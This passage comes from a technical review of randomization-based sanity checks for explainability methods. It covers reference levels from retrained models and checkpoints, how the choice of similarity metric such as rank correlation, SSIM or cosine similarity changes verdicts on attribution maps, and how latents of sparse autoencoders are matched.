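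*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) takes Yona and Greenfeld's results to mean that, for some combinations of explainer and task, the network's built-in tendencies are strong enough to produce convincing maps. On this reading, a failed test reveals only such a combination and does not prove that the explainer is insensitive to weights in general. The explainer may still be useless for debugging on such a task, even if its maps are correct for both networks.

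Another advantage of the added-shape task is that the tester knows which object each network must use, and so can check whether the map moves to the right place. Comparing the map with one from a random network only shows whether the map changes.

### A second training run as a reference level

Suppose the maps of a trained network and a random one have a similarity of 0.35. If the maps of two networks trained with different seeds have a similarity of 0.85, the random network's map lacks most of the similarity that another trained network's map would have. If their similarity is only 0.38, the random network's map is almost as close to the studied model's map as another trained network's is, so the 0.35 is almost no evidence that the explanation reflects learning.

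A low reference level can mean that the explainer is noisy or that the trained networks really do differ. Running the explainer twice on the same network helps distinguish these cases. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) made this comparison on data from online courses, using five networks trained with different seeds and five runs of the explainer on a single network. The importance scores varied much more between networks than between runs of the explainer.

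Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured both levels for text classifiers. They used four datasets and four pretrained language models, which makes 16 combinations. For each combination they trained two classifiers with different starting values and also prepared an untrained one. They then took the quarter of the tokens that each explanation rated most important, and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. Two random choices would overlap by about 14 per cent. The averages over the 16 combinations were:

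| Explainer | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 50 per cent for integrated gradients is a small change from the reference level of 56 per cent, though it might look substantial without that reference. KernelSHAP is the only method with a large gap.

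The untrained classifier is only partly random, though, because Zafar and colleagues reinitialized the layers on top of the language model and kept the rest from the first trained classifier. Their comparison is therefore like the first step of a cascade, where Binder and colleagues argue that some similarity is legitimate. This could also explain an exception in the results. For the language model RoBERTa on a set of film reviews, even KernelSHAP's overlap was 85 per cent between the trained and untrained classifiers and 50 per cent between the two trained ones. The second trained classifier may not share its lower layers with the first, as the untrained one does.

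The follow-up *More Than Words* (2021) reports that one untrained classifier was almost as accurate as the trained one on a two-class task. Five other random seeds gave accuracies of 6, 28, 49, 29 and 71 per cent. Always choosing the same class would give 29 or 71 per cent, so it can't explain the 6 per cent result. That classifier separated the classes well but swapped their labels, which means the network must still contain much of the information that distinguishes them. A tester should check the accuracy of several null models before relying on one.

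The gradient and integrated gradients depend only on the function that a network computes from its token vectors, so two networks that compute the same function get identical maps. If the maps differ, the functions differ, even where the labels agree. For example, a film review may contain several words of praise, and each classifier may rely on different ones. Disagreement between the maps of two trained classifiers therefore does not show that these two explainers failed, although Zafar and colleagues treat it as a failure because the classifiers give the same label to the vast majority of texts.

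How closely the explanations of trained networks agree also depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model on each dataset, changing only the seed. They kept copies with similar accuracy and used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain texts that all of these copies labelled the same way. Then they correlated each copy's relevance map with the average map of the others.

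The correlation was close to 1 when the task was to tell sentences containing "John" from the same sentences with "James". When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, although the classifiers were still perfectly accurate. Agreement also differed significantly between two realistic tasks, sorting physics from mathematics abstracts and news from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts are easier to tell apart by vocabulary alone. A reference level taken from one task, or even one class, may therefore be wrong for another.

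These correlations with an average map are also higher than those between two single maps, because averaging removes noise. If each map consists of a common part plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to about 0.49 between two maps. The lower figure is the appropriate one for a tester who compares single maps.

The reference model should be of the same kind as the studied model. Across 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) found that explanations agreed strongly between models of the same kind but much less between kinds, such as tree-based and linear models, even when their predictions were identical. The choice of similarity metric also matters. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how models rank whole regions of an image, and the correlations between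 these rankings stayed stable across seeds, although individual maps can vary.

With several trained and several random networks, a tester can also calculate a p-value for an output comparison. Suppose there are five of each. The tester subtracts the average similarity between trained and random networks from the average similarity among the trained ones, then repeats the calculation for every way of labelling five of the ten networks as trained. There are 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. This is practical for small classifiers, but for a large language model it would mean paying for pretraining five times.

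### A curve over checkpoints

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Comparing the explanations for each checkpoint with those for the final model gives a similarity curve rather than a single result. Suppose a model's accuracy on a grammar test rises from chance to 90 per cent between steps 500 and 2,000. If the similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over the same steps, the explanations may well reflect what the model learned about grammar. If the similarity is already 0.8 at step 500, they reflect something else, and the similarity at step 0, before any training, shows whether the model had to learn it.

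*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reports that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model went from near chance to over 90 per cent on a test of subject–verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, out of 286 billion in the full run. Checkpoints from before and after this rise make a good pair for testing an explanation that supposedly concerns agreement, because they differ greatly in that ability and much less in the amount of training.

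For attribution methods, the tester only has to apply the same formula to each checkpoint. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) followed the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think through 12 later checkpoints on cases that an early checkpoint had failed. Importance shifted between parts of the prompt most during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and less during the reinforcement learning that followed. These shifts show that the attributions respond to training, but not that they are correct.

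Sparse autoencoders are harder to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a case in which two autoencoders trained on the same activations shared only 30 per cent of their latents. The forum post *sparse features through time* reports successful matching of latents between checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, but *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such matching error-prone.

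A crosscoder avoids the matching by training a single dictionary on many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Each latent has one activation for a given token in a text, f(x), but a separate direction at every checkpoint θ:

âᶿ(x) = Wᶿ f(x) + bᶿ

Here âᶿ(x) is the rebuilt activation vector. The length of a latent's column in Wᶿ indicates how strongly the latent is present at checkpoint θ. Training penalizes long columns, so if a latent does not help rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, its column there should shrink.

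Most of the latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random network at step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. For a randomization test, tracking each latent is more useful than averaging a score over the dictionary, because it identifies which latents describe something that was there before training. However, the result relies on one draw of the initial weights, and the dictionaries are not independent because the crosscoder computes f(x) from all the checkpoints together. Ge and colleagues partly address this dependence by training separate autoencoders on each checkpoint, which rebuilt the activations about equally well.

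Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, instead trained a chain of autoencoders, starting each from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder. For each latent, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most at the end of training. They measured how similar the model's activations for those tokens were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with activations for randomly chosen tokens. Latents for single tokens, such as "century", usually scored high from the start. Latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication, started lower and rose gradually. The high early scores for single-token latents agree with the results of Heap and colleagues, who found such latents in random models.

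The result also depends on which property of a latent the tester compares. Ge and colleagues found that most latents' directions after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to their directions before it. Xu and colleagues found that directions often kept drifting after a latent's meaning had settled, so comparing directions would show a large change even when the latent is still active on the same texts.

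A checkpoint's outputs can understate what it has learned. After "The keys to the cabinet", the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 prefers "is" to "are". When He and colleagues kept its last activations but converted them into predictions with the final model's output matrix, the preference switched to "are". Simple classifiers could also read from the activations whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's outputs reflected it. A verbalizer that described the subject as plural at that checkpoint could be right even though the model chose the wrong verb. A tester should therefore compare the explainer's curve with a probe's curve on the same activations, as well as with the model's accuracy.

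## How rank correlation and structural similarity change the verdict on attribution maps

A similarity metric compares the studied model's map with the null model's map and gives a single number. Different metrics can give completely different results for the same two maps. Adebayo and colleagues used four metrics, and some of their verdicts would have changed if they had relied on a different one. Dembinsky and colleagues let the tester choose any suitable metric.

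### What each metric measures

Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the values in two maps. The tester ranks the d pixels of each map and takes the difference Dᵢ between each pixel's two ranks. If no values are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ Dᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)).

To compute the rank correlation between two attribution maps, the tester ranks the pixels in each map, gives tied pixels the average of the ranks they occupy, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

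The tester can rank the signed values or, as *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does, the absolute values. Suppose the trained network's map is (4, −3, 2, 1) and the random network's map is (−4, 3, 2, −1). The absolute rank correlation is 1, because both maps put the pixels in the same order of size. The signed rank correlation is −0.8, because the pixel that counted most strongly for the class now counts most strongly against it.

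The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps in small windows. For windows A and B at the same position, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB,

SSIM(A, B) = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)].

The first factor compares the average levels, and the second compares the contrast and the pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by a number close to zero. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows. The index lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 only when the images are identical, according to *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the index to scientific data.

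A histogram of gradients (HOG) records how strongly the values in each block of the map change in each direction. The tester then correlates the histograms of the two maps. Cosine similarity treats each map as one long vector and divides the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths.

| Metric | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Spearman | The order from most negative to most positive | The sizes of the values and which pixels are neighbours |
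| Absolute Spearman | The order by size | The same, plus whether a pixel counts for or against the class |
| SSIM | Mean, variance and covariance in each window | Differences that are small compared with the constants |
| HOG correlation | The direction and strength of edges in each block | The average level of the map and exact positions within a block |
| Cosine similarity | The relative sizes of all the values, with signs | The overall scale and which pixels are neighbours |

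*Hidden Monotonicity* reports that after the last layers of VGG-16 were reinitialized, one explainer's maps had a HOG correlation of about 0.99 and a signed rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. A change of scale could produce this pattern if the maps were not rescaled before the comparison. Halving every value in a map leaves the rank order unchanged, but in windows with nonzero means it reduces each factor of SSIM to about 0.8 and their product to about 0.64.

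Cosine similarity can mislead in the opposite direction, by making unrelated maps look similar. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps from an image classifier's built-in explainer before and after full randomization, on 28 images. The cosine similarity was 0.963, but the rank correlation was −0.163. The top tenth of the pixels overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected from unrelated rankings. Smooth positive maps have high cosine similarity because their values are all close to a common level. For example, two unrelated maps, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

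The paper calls integrated gradients the most sensitive method on all four of its measures, but its results support this for only two. Integrated gradients had the lowest cosine similarity, at 0.628, and the largest divergence between the two distributions of importance. However, its top-pixel overlap of 0.225 was the second highest of the six methods.

### Signs and shared zeros

When Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, the shape of a bird was still visible in the integrated-gradients maps after they had randomized several blocks. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation all stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, and its curves for integrated gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincided. That metric gives no reason to prefer the gradient to the other two, yet of the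 three, the paper lists only the gradient among the methods that pass.

The HOG correlation stayed high even though it was computed on signed maps. The software the researchers used treats a change from dark to light the same as a change from light to dark, so reversing every sign in a map doesn't change the histograms.

In the earlier workshop version of this work, Adebayo and colleagues argued that an attribution map is mainly useful for ranking the parts of an input, which makes rank correlation a natural choice, and they found that the maps of trained and random networks were similar. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected to that version in *A Note About*. They repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST images and traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis, taking absolute values and including pixels that are zero for every network.

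With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, and nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Sundararajan and Taly showed that shared zeros can raise rank correlation, using random positive vectors of 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image. When the same half of the entries was zero in both vectors, the rank correlation was above 0.8, although the other entries were unrelated.

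A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let z be the share of entries that are zero in both vectors. The other entries rank half a list higher on average in both vectors, which creates a correlation of about

ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²).

Shared zeros alone produce a rank correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are exactly black, and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. If only 1 per cent are, as might be the case in a photograph, the correlation is 0.03. Shared zeros can therefore explain the high correlations on MNIST but probably not those on ImageNet.

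To remove the effect, Sundararajan and Taly computed the correlation only over pixels that are nonzero in the image. The correlation then dropped sharply when they randomized the output layer, but levelled off at about 0.4 instead of zero. They attribute the remaining correlation to the image, which is a factor in both maps. When they multiplied MNIST images by pairs of random vectors, the absolute rank correlation between the products averaged 0.424. If the gradients are random and normally distributed, a pixel ten times as bright as another gets the larger importance about 94 per cent of the time, so two such maps tend to rank bright pixels above faint ones.

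When the researchers kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero. Parts of a digit 8 switched from positive to negative as they randomized the network. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The researchers recommend showing positive and negative importance separately, but say more work is needed on how people read such pictures.

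They also point out that normalizing each map hides a change in magnitude. The values in an integrated-gradients map add up to the class score for the image minus the score for the baseline, and this sum approached zero as they randomized the network. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing hides this, but argue that it does not affect how people perceive the maps. The sum may also have shrunk simply because the new weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and a network with such small weights gives small scores whatever it has learned. A null model with the scale of the trained weights might not show the same drop.

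Sundararajan and Taly make a good case that integrated gradients depends on the learned weights, at least on MNIST, but they do not claim that the method is trustworthy. The result of Adebayo and colleagues still matters to anyone who displays absolute values, because without the signs, the map may look much the same for a random network. The metric should therefore be signed if the analyst reads the signs, and absolute if the analyst only looks at which regions are bright.

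The value of 0.424 is a useful reference level because it is the similarity that the image alone produces. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth's weather and climate, includes such references in its test. It randomizes the weights with five seeds and measures how the trained network's maps correlate with those of the random networks, how the random networks' maps correlate with each other, and how each map correlates with the input. If the trained and random maps are no more alike than two random ones, their similarity is not evidence for or against a dependence on training.

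*GNN-VIEW* also uses Pearson correlation instead of Spearman, because many of its importance values are close to zero and would inflate a rank correlation. Switching to Pearson only partly solves this problem if the tester takes absolute values. If two otherwise unrelated maps are zero in the same 80 per cent of entries, and their other absolute values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their Pearson correlation is still 0.71 and their rank correlation is 0.98. Keeping the signs brings both to about zero.

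### Low scores for noise and high scores for flat patches

Binder and colleagues prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that an uninformative map can get close to the best possible SSIM in a randomization test. They consider windows at the same position in two maps, with fixed means and a covariance that is zero or positive. Only the second factor of SSIM contains the covariance, and its numerator, 2σ_AB + C₂, is smallest when σ_AB is zero. The first factor is at most 1 in absolute value, because 2|μ_A μ_B| never exceeds μ_A² + μ_B². The lowest expected SSIM is therefore no more than

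C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

A map of random noise has zero expected covariance with any other map, so it reaches this minimum. If covariances could be negative, lower values would be possible, but noise would still score very low. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error, where noise gives the largest expected difference. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does. A low score for a gradient map may therefore come from this noise-like variation or from the change of model, and the metric cannot distinguish the two.

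The bound falls as the variance within the windows rises. For maps with values between 0 and 1, a common choice is C₂ = 0.0009. If both windows have a variance of 0.05, the bound is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. If both have a variance of 0.0001, it is 0.0009/0.0011, or about 0.82. In nearly flat patches, the constant outweighs the variances, so the second factor is close to 1 even when the patterns are uncorrelated. Smooth maps can therefore get a high SSIM, and noisy maps a low one, for reasons unrelated to the network.

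This may explain GradCAM's high SSIM scores. Adebayo and colleagues say GradCAM passes, but in their SSIM plot for Inception v3 it is clustered at the top with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the two methods they say fail. GradCAM enlarges a coarse grid, 8 cells by 8 in this network, to the size of the image, so each cell becomes about 37 pixels wide. If neighbouring cells differ by 0.3, the map changes by only 0.008 per pixel, and a window 5 pixels wide has a variance of about 0.0001. The first factor could still lower the score if the average level changed, but it is also close to 1 wherever both maps are near zero. GradCAM's high SSIM is therefore weak evidence that it ignores the weights, although a tester who used SSIM alone would have failed it.

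The researchers calibrated their metrics only against noise. The average SSIM was below 0.001, both between a gradient map and a random map and between two random maps. Random maps vary strongly in every window, which makes SSIM's denominator large, so this check could not measure how high the score is for two unrelated smooth maps. Comparing GradCAM's maps for different photographs would be a better check for that method.

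SSIM also depends on how the tester scales the maps. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value. Suppose most values in a map of 10,000 pixels have an absolute value of 0.1, and a single pixel has a value of 1. If that pixel's value rises to 5, dividing by the maximum shrinks all the other values by a factor of 5 and their variances by a factor of 25, so a window variance of 0.01 becomes 0.0004. Changing one pixel this way in both maps raises the bound from 0.04 to 0.53.

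Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the root mean square instead:

A / √((1/HW) Σ A²ₕ,w),

where H and W are the map's height and width. In the example, the extreme pixel changes this divisor by only about 11 per cent. Zero also keeps its meaning of no contribution, which subtracting the mean would destroy. Rank correlation and cosine similarity are unaffected by either divisor. For SSIM the tester should report the constants as well as the scaling, since a C₂ suited to values between 0 and 1 has much less influence once typical values are around 1.

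Signed maps cause a further problem, because SSIM was designed for images with positive values. Reversing every sign in a window with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05 makes both SSIM factors negative, so their product is about 0.98, close to the score for a perfect match. With a mean of zero, the same reversal gives about −0.98. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) warns that the index can give unintuitive and sometimes undefined results, even for realistic images.

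Dropping SSIM does not resolve all of these objections. *Playing the network backward* omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues on input structure that survives randomization. It reports the rank correlation of absolute values instead. But Binder and colleagues say that such structure raises similarity most when the values are absolute, so this metric has the same weakness.

### Images, text and the input multiplier

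Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, separated the effect of the image from that of the gradient by comparing the usual integrated gradients with a version that leaves out the final multiplication by the input minus the baseline. In a cascading randomization of an Inception classifier, the maps without this multiplication looked random from the third step, while those with it still showed the image. The SSIM was almost half as high without the multiplication.

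The result again depends on the metric. The researchers also computed rank correlations, which fell close to zero for both versions after the first step and stayed there. The multiplier therefore preserves local structure that raises SSIM, but not the rank order of the pixels. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compute their maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the structure comes from the input.

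They then applied the test to BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Both versions changed as soon as the first layer was random, with a median cosine similarity close to zero. Each token in BERT has a vector with hundreds of entries, whereas a pixel has only one brightness or three colour values. To get one number per token, the researchers added up the importance of its entries. Positive and negative contributions can cancel in the sum, which leaves little trace of the multiplier.

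Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. Their main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, so part of the contrast could come from the metrics. Rank correlation, the only metric the two experiments share, had a median near zero for both and varied more for text, so the difference in sensitivity largely disappears on that metric. The evidence is also limited to single examples with ten randomizations per step, and sets of ten examples used as a check.

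Their experiments show that numerical error can also lower similarity. Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. Randomization can make a network's output change more abruptly, which makes the approximation worse and the map noisier. Infidelity, a measure of error in the image maps, rose from about 2.8 for the trained network to over 12 million at one stage of the cascade. Some of this increase may come from larger outputs, since infidelity grows with their scale. A tester can check for numerical error by doubling the number of points and seeing whether the random network's map changes.

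### Averaging away the noise

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs to the randomization test. Smooth MPRT (the initials stand for "model parameter randomisation test") keeps the similarity metric but removes noise from the maps first. The tester adds small random disturbances to the input N times and computes an explanation eᵢ of each disturbed copy for the trained network, and êᵢ for the randomized one. The score compares the averages:

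q = ρ((1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ, (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ),

where ρ can be any similarity metric. Hedström and colleagues used SSIM and recommend N = 50, because the results changed little with more copies.

The averaging works if the noise in a map differs from copy to copy and the meaningful part does not. Suppose the meaningful parts of two maps have a correlation of 0.5, but the noise in each map has four times the variance of the meaningful part. The correlation between the maps is then only 0.10, which makes the explainer look far more sensitive to the weights than it is. Averaging 50 copies divides the noise variance by 50 and raises the correlation to 0.46.

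In experiments on 1000 ImageNet photographs, with layers randomized from the input upwards, averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods a lot but barely affected Guided Backpropagation or a version of relevance propagation. The largest gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This supports the claim that SSIM favours noisy maps. But roughly nine-tenths of each gap remained, so the noise removed by averaging explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

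Averaging the maps before scoring them assumes that noise is a defect of the measurement, but Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a property of the explainer. A user who looks at an ordinary gradient map sees the noise, so a score for the averaged map describes a cleaner explanation than the user receives. Averaging also makes maps smoother, and smoother patches can raise SSIM even if no common pattern emerges. A signed rank correlation on the same averages would help distinguish the effect of smoothing from a common pattern. Averaging requires 50 times as many explanations, and for SmoothGrad it is partly redundant because SmoothGrad already averages over noisy inputs.

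### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The other repair, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. The tester randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex its map is than the trained network's map. Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram. The tester sorts the importance values into bins by size, 100 in the experiments, and lets pᵢ be the share of pixels in bin i. Then

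ξ(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ and q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

A positive q means complexity rose. Suppose a trained network's map has 90 per cent of its pixels in one bin and the rest spread evenly over ten others, while the random network's map is spread evenly over 20 bins. The entropy rises from 0.56 to 3.00, and q is about 4.4. If another explainer's map is spread evenly over 20 bins for the trained network and 30 for the random one, q is only 0.14.

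This removes the advantage of pure noise, whose histogram is about the same before and after randomization. Random maps consistently scored lower on this test than on the original one, although in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of relevance propagation scored slightly lower than the random maps.

The rankings changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, although the original test ranks it below them. A likely reason is that Guided Backpropagation's maps are clean for a trained network and have more room to become complex, while gradient maps are noisy from the start. No method was best in all four combinations of network and dataset.

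The new score has a serious weakness, because a histogram does not record where the values are. If randomization moved the highlight from a dog to the sky without changing its size or brightness, q would be zero, the same as if the map had not changed. The test also assumes that a random network should produce a more complex explanation than a trained one. This assumption fails for the constant maps that LIME and KernelSHAP gave for a fully randomized ResNet-50 in *Playing the network backward*. A constant map has zero entropy, so q would be −1, the lowest possible score.

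Hedström and colleagues compared the three versions of the test by disturbing the inputs or the weights and checking how the scores responded. A reliable test should give similar scores and rankings after a minor disturbance and different ones after a severe disturbance. One of the two repaired versions did best in all 16 combinations of task and set of explainers, though sometimes by very little. On one set of methods for VGG-16, the three versions scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650, where 1 would be perfect. In the clearest case, on MNIST, the entropy test scored 0.740 and the original 0.600. These figures measure consistency, and a consistent test can still miss something important, such as the position of the highlight.

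*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* pairs the entropy test with a measure that uses SSIM to compare one network's maps for two classes. The two complement each other somewhat because SSIM, unlike entropy, depends on where the values are in the map. But flat patches are still a problem for the SSIM measure, so an explainer that produces smooth maps could look insensitive to the class.

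### Masks that are mostly zeros

A selector network returns a mask that hides most of the image, so shared zeros and flat patches both affect its similarity scores. Suppose the original mask and the mask from a selector retrained on a random classifier each keep one compact region covering 10 per cent of the image, and the regions do not overlap. Both masks are zero over the remaining 80 per cent. SSIM is exactly 1 in windows where both masks are zero, and close to 0 in windows that touch either region. The average SSIM is therefore a little under 0.8, so the selector appears to fail the test even though the masks share no selected pixels. The cosine similarity is 0 and the rank correlation is −0.11, so the selector passes on either of those metrics.

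Rank correlation is less reliable when a mask has soft edges and its hidden pixels have tiny values instead of exact zeros. Most of the ranking then depends on differences that have no visible effect on the mask, such as 0.0001 versus 0.0002. If those differences follow image brightness or a bias of the selector's architecture, two masks can select different objects and still have a high rank correlation. Setting values below a stated threshold to zero avoids this, but the tester should check that the verdict does not depend on the threshold.

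Leaving out the zeros, as Sundararajan and Taly did for integrated gradients, would be a mistake here because it would discard part of the explanation. The image and the baseline fixed their zeros, so leaving them out lost no information about the network. A zero in a mask is the selector's estimate that a pixel is irrelevant, and it can change when the classifier changes.

The entropy test also works poorly for masks. A mask that moves to another object of the same size keeps the same histogram and scores zero. A mask of ones and zeros that grows from 1 to 5 per cent of the image scores about 2.5, even if it stays on the same object. The score would then mainly measure the size of the mask, which often depends on a penalty the designer chose.

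A more suitable metric is the overlap between the pixels that the masks select, similar to the overlap that Zafar and colleagues measured for tokens. Two random masks that each cover 10 per cent of the image have an expected overlap of about 5 per cent. Real masks will often overlap more than that because photographers put objects in the centre. The tester can estimate this effect by pairing each original mask with the retrained selector's mask for a different photograph. If the overlap is no higher for masks of the same photograph than for masks of different photographs, the two selectors share only general tendencies, such as selecting the centre. As with other learned explainers, a second selector trained on the original classifier gives the upper reference.

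## How feature matching changes the verdict on sparse autoencoders

A tester can compare two attribution maps of the same photograph pixel by pixel, but the latents of two sparse autoencoders have no shared order. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction in proportion to that response. As Paulo and Belrose point out, reordering the latents does not change what the autoencoder computes, as long as each encoder vector stays with its decoder vector. Latent 7 in one autoencoder may therefore be identical to latent 20,315 in another. The tester has to pair the latents before comparing them, and the pairing rule can change the result.

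### Ways to pair latents

Nearest-neighbour matching takes each latent in dictionary A and finds the latent in dictionary B whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity with its own. Several latents in A can have the same neighbour in B, and the result can change if A and B swap roles. One-to-one assignment gives each latent its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximise total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment efficiently.

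Suppose A and B have two latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The nearest neighbour of both a₁ and a₂ is b₁, so at a threshold of 0.7 both latents in A have a match. One-to-one assignment pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because their total similarity, 0.3 + 0.8, is more than 0.9 + 0.1. Now only a₂ has a match, and the assignment has split up the most similar pair, a₁ and b₁.

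Such conflicts seem to be rare between dictionaries of the same size trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched latents was essentially the same under both rules. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.978 between the two sets of matched latents, where 1 means identical sets. The choice of rule matters more when the dictionaries differ in size. If A has 64,000 latents and B has 16,000, one-to-one assignment leaves at least three-quarters of A's latents unmatched, however similar the dictionaries are.

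Activation matching runs both models on the same inputs and pairs latents whose activations rise and fall together, without comparing their vectors. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes a more consistent way of learning dictionaries, used a version of this as a check. It recorded each latent's mean activation on each of 50,000 photographs and paired latents by the cosine similarity between these records. On three seeds for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the competing methods ranked in the same order with this pairing as with decoder vectors, on all three measures of consistency. Decoder vectors take less computing because the tester doesn't need to run the model, and the result supports using them when both dictionaries come from the same model.

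### Directions from separately trained models

Comparing decoder vectors assumes that both dictionaries use the same coordinates, but nothing ensures this when two models are trained separately. Suppose one network computes an activation h and then applies a weight matrix W to it. A second network computes Qh, where Q is a rotation, and applies WQᵀ. The rotations cancel, so the networks have identical outputs. A latent with decoder vector d in the first network corresponds to one with vector Qd in the second. If d is (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, Qd is (0, 1). The cosine similarity is zero, although the two latents are active on the same texts.

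Direction matching is misleading in most randomization tests because a model with reinitialized weights has its own coordinates. Its decoder vectors will look unrelated to the studied model's even if the latents respond to the same words, so almost any autoencoder would pass the test. A null model that keeps the trained embeddings is a partial exception, because skip connections carry the embeddings into later layers in their original coordinates.

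One remedy is to align the coordinates first. The tester runs both models on the same text, finds the rotation that brings the null model's activations closest to the studied model's, and applies it to the null model's decoder vectors. For a random network, even the best rotation may fit poorly, and a low similarity after a poor alignment shows little about the latents. The tester should therefore report how well the rotation fits on text that was not used to find it.

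Activation matching avoids the problem but needs a suitable reference level. A "Stark" token latent in a random transformer, like those Heap and colleagues found, would match a "Stark" latent in a trained model very closely. That match would be correct because both latents respond to the same token. The tester should therefore look separately at latents that respond to many different tokens.

### The similarity of unrelated directions

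A latent's best match is the maximum of many cosine similarities, so it can look impressive by chance. Let u be a fixed unit vector and v₁, …, vₘ random unit vectors in n dimensions. Each cosine u·vⱼ is zero on average and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If M is the largest of the m cosines, then for any positive λ,

exp(λ E[M]) ≤ Σⱼ E[exp(λ u·vⱼ)] ≤ m exp(λ²/2n).

Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln m)/λ + λ/(2n). The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2n ln m), so

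E[M] ≤ √(2 ln m / n).

For 3,200 vectors in 100 dimensions, the bound is about 0.40. For 73,728 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, it is about 0.10. A mean best cosine of 0.35 could therefore arise by chance in a small synthetic experiment, but would be well above chance in a language model. The size of the dictionary affects the bound much less than the dimension does. A hundred times as many vectors in 100 dimensions would raise the bound only from 0.40 to 0.50.

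The formula assumes every direction is equally likely, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the 73,728 vectors were confined to 100 of the 2,304 dimensions, the bound would rise from 0.10 to 0.47. A tester can estimate a more realistic chance level by drawing random vectors with the same covariance as the activations and matching them to the dictionary in the usual way.

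Matching latents by their activations also produces some similarity by chance. Mean activations are never negative, so unrelated latents can have a high cosine similarity, just as unrelated smooth attribution maps can. Shuffling the order of the inputs for one dictionary before matching shows how much similarity to expect by chance. Correlation is also safer than cosine similarity because it subtracts each latent's average.

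### Thresholds and stricter definitions

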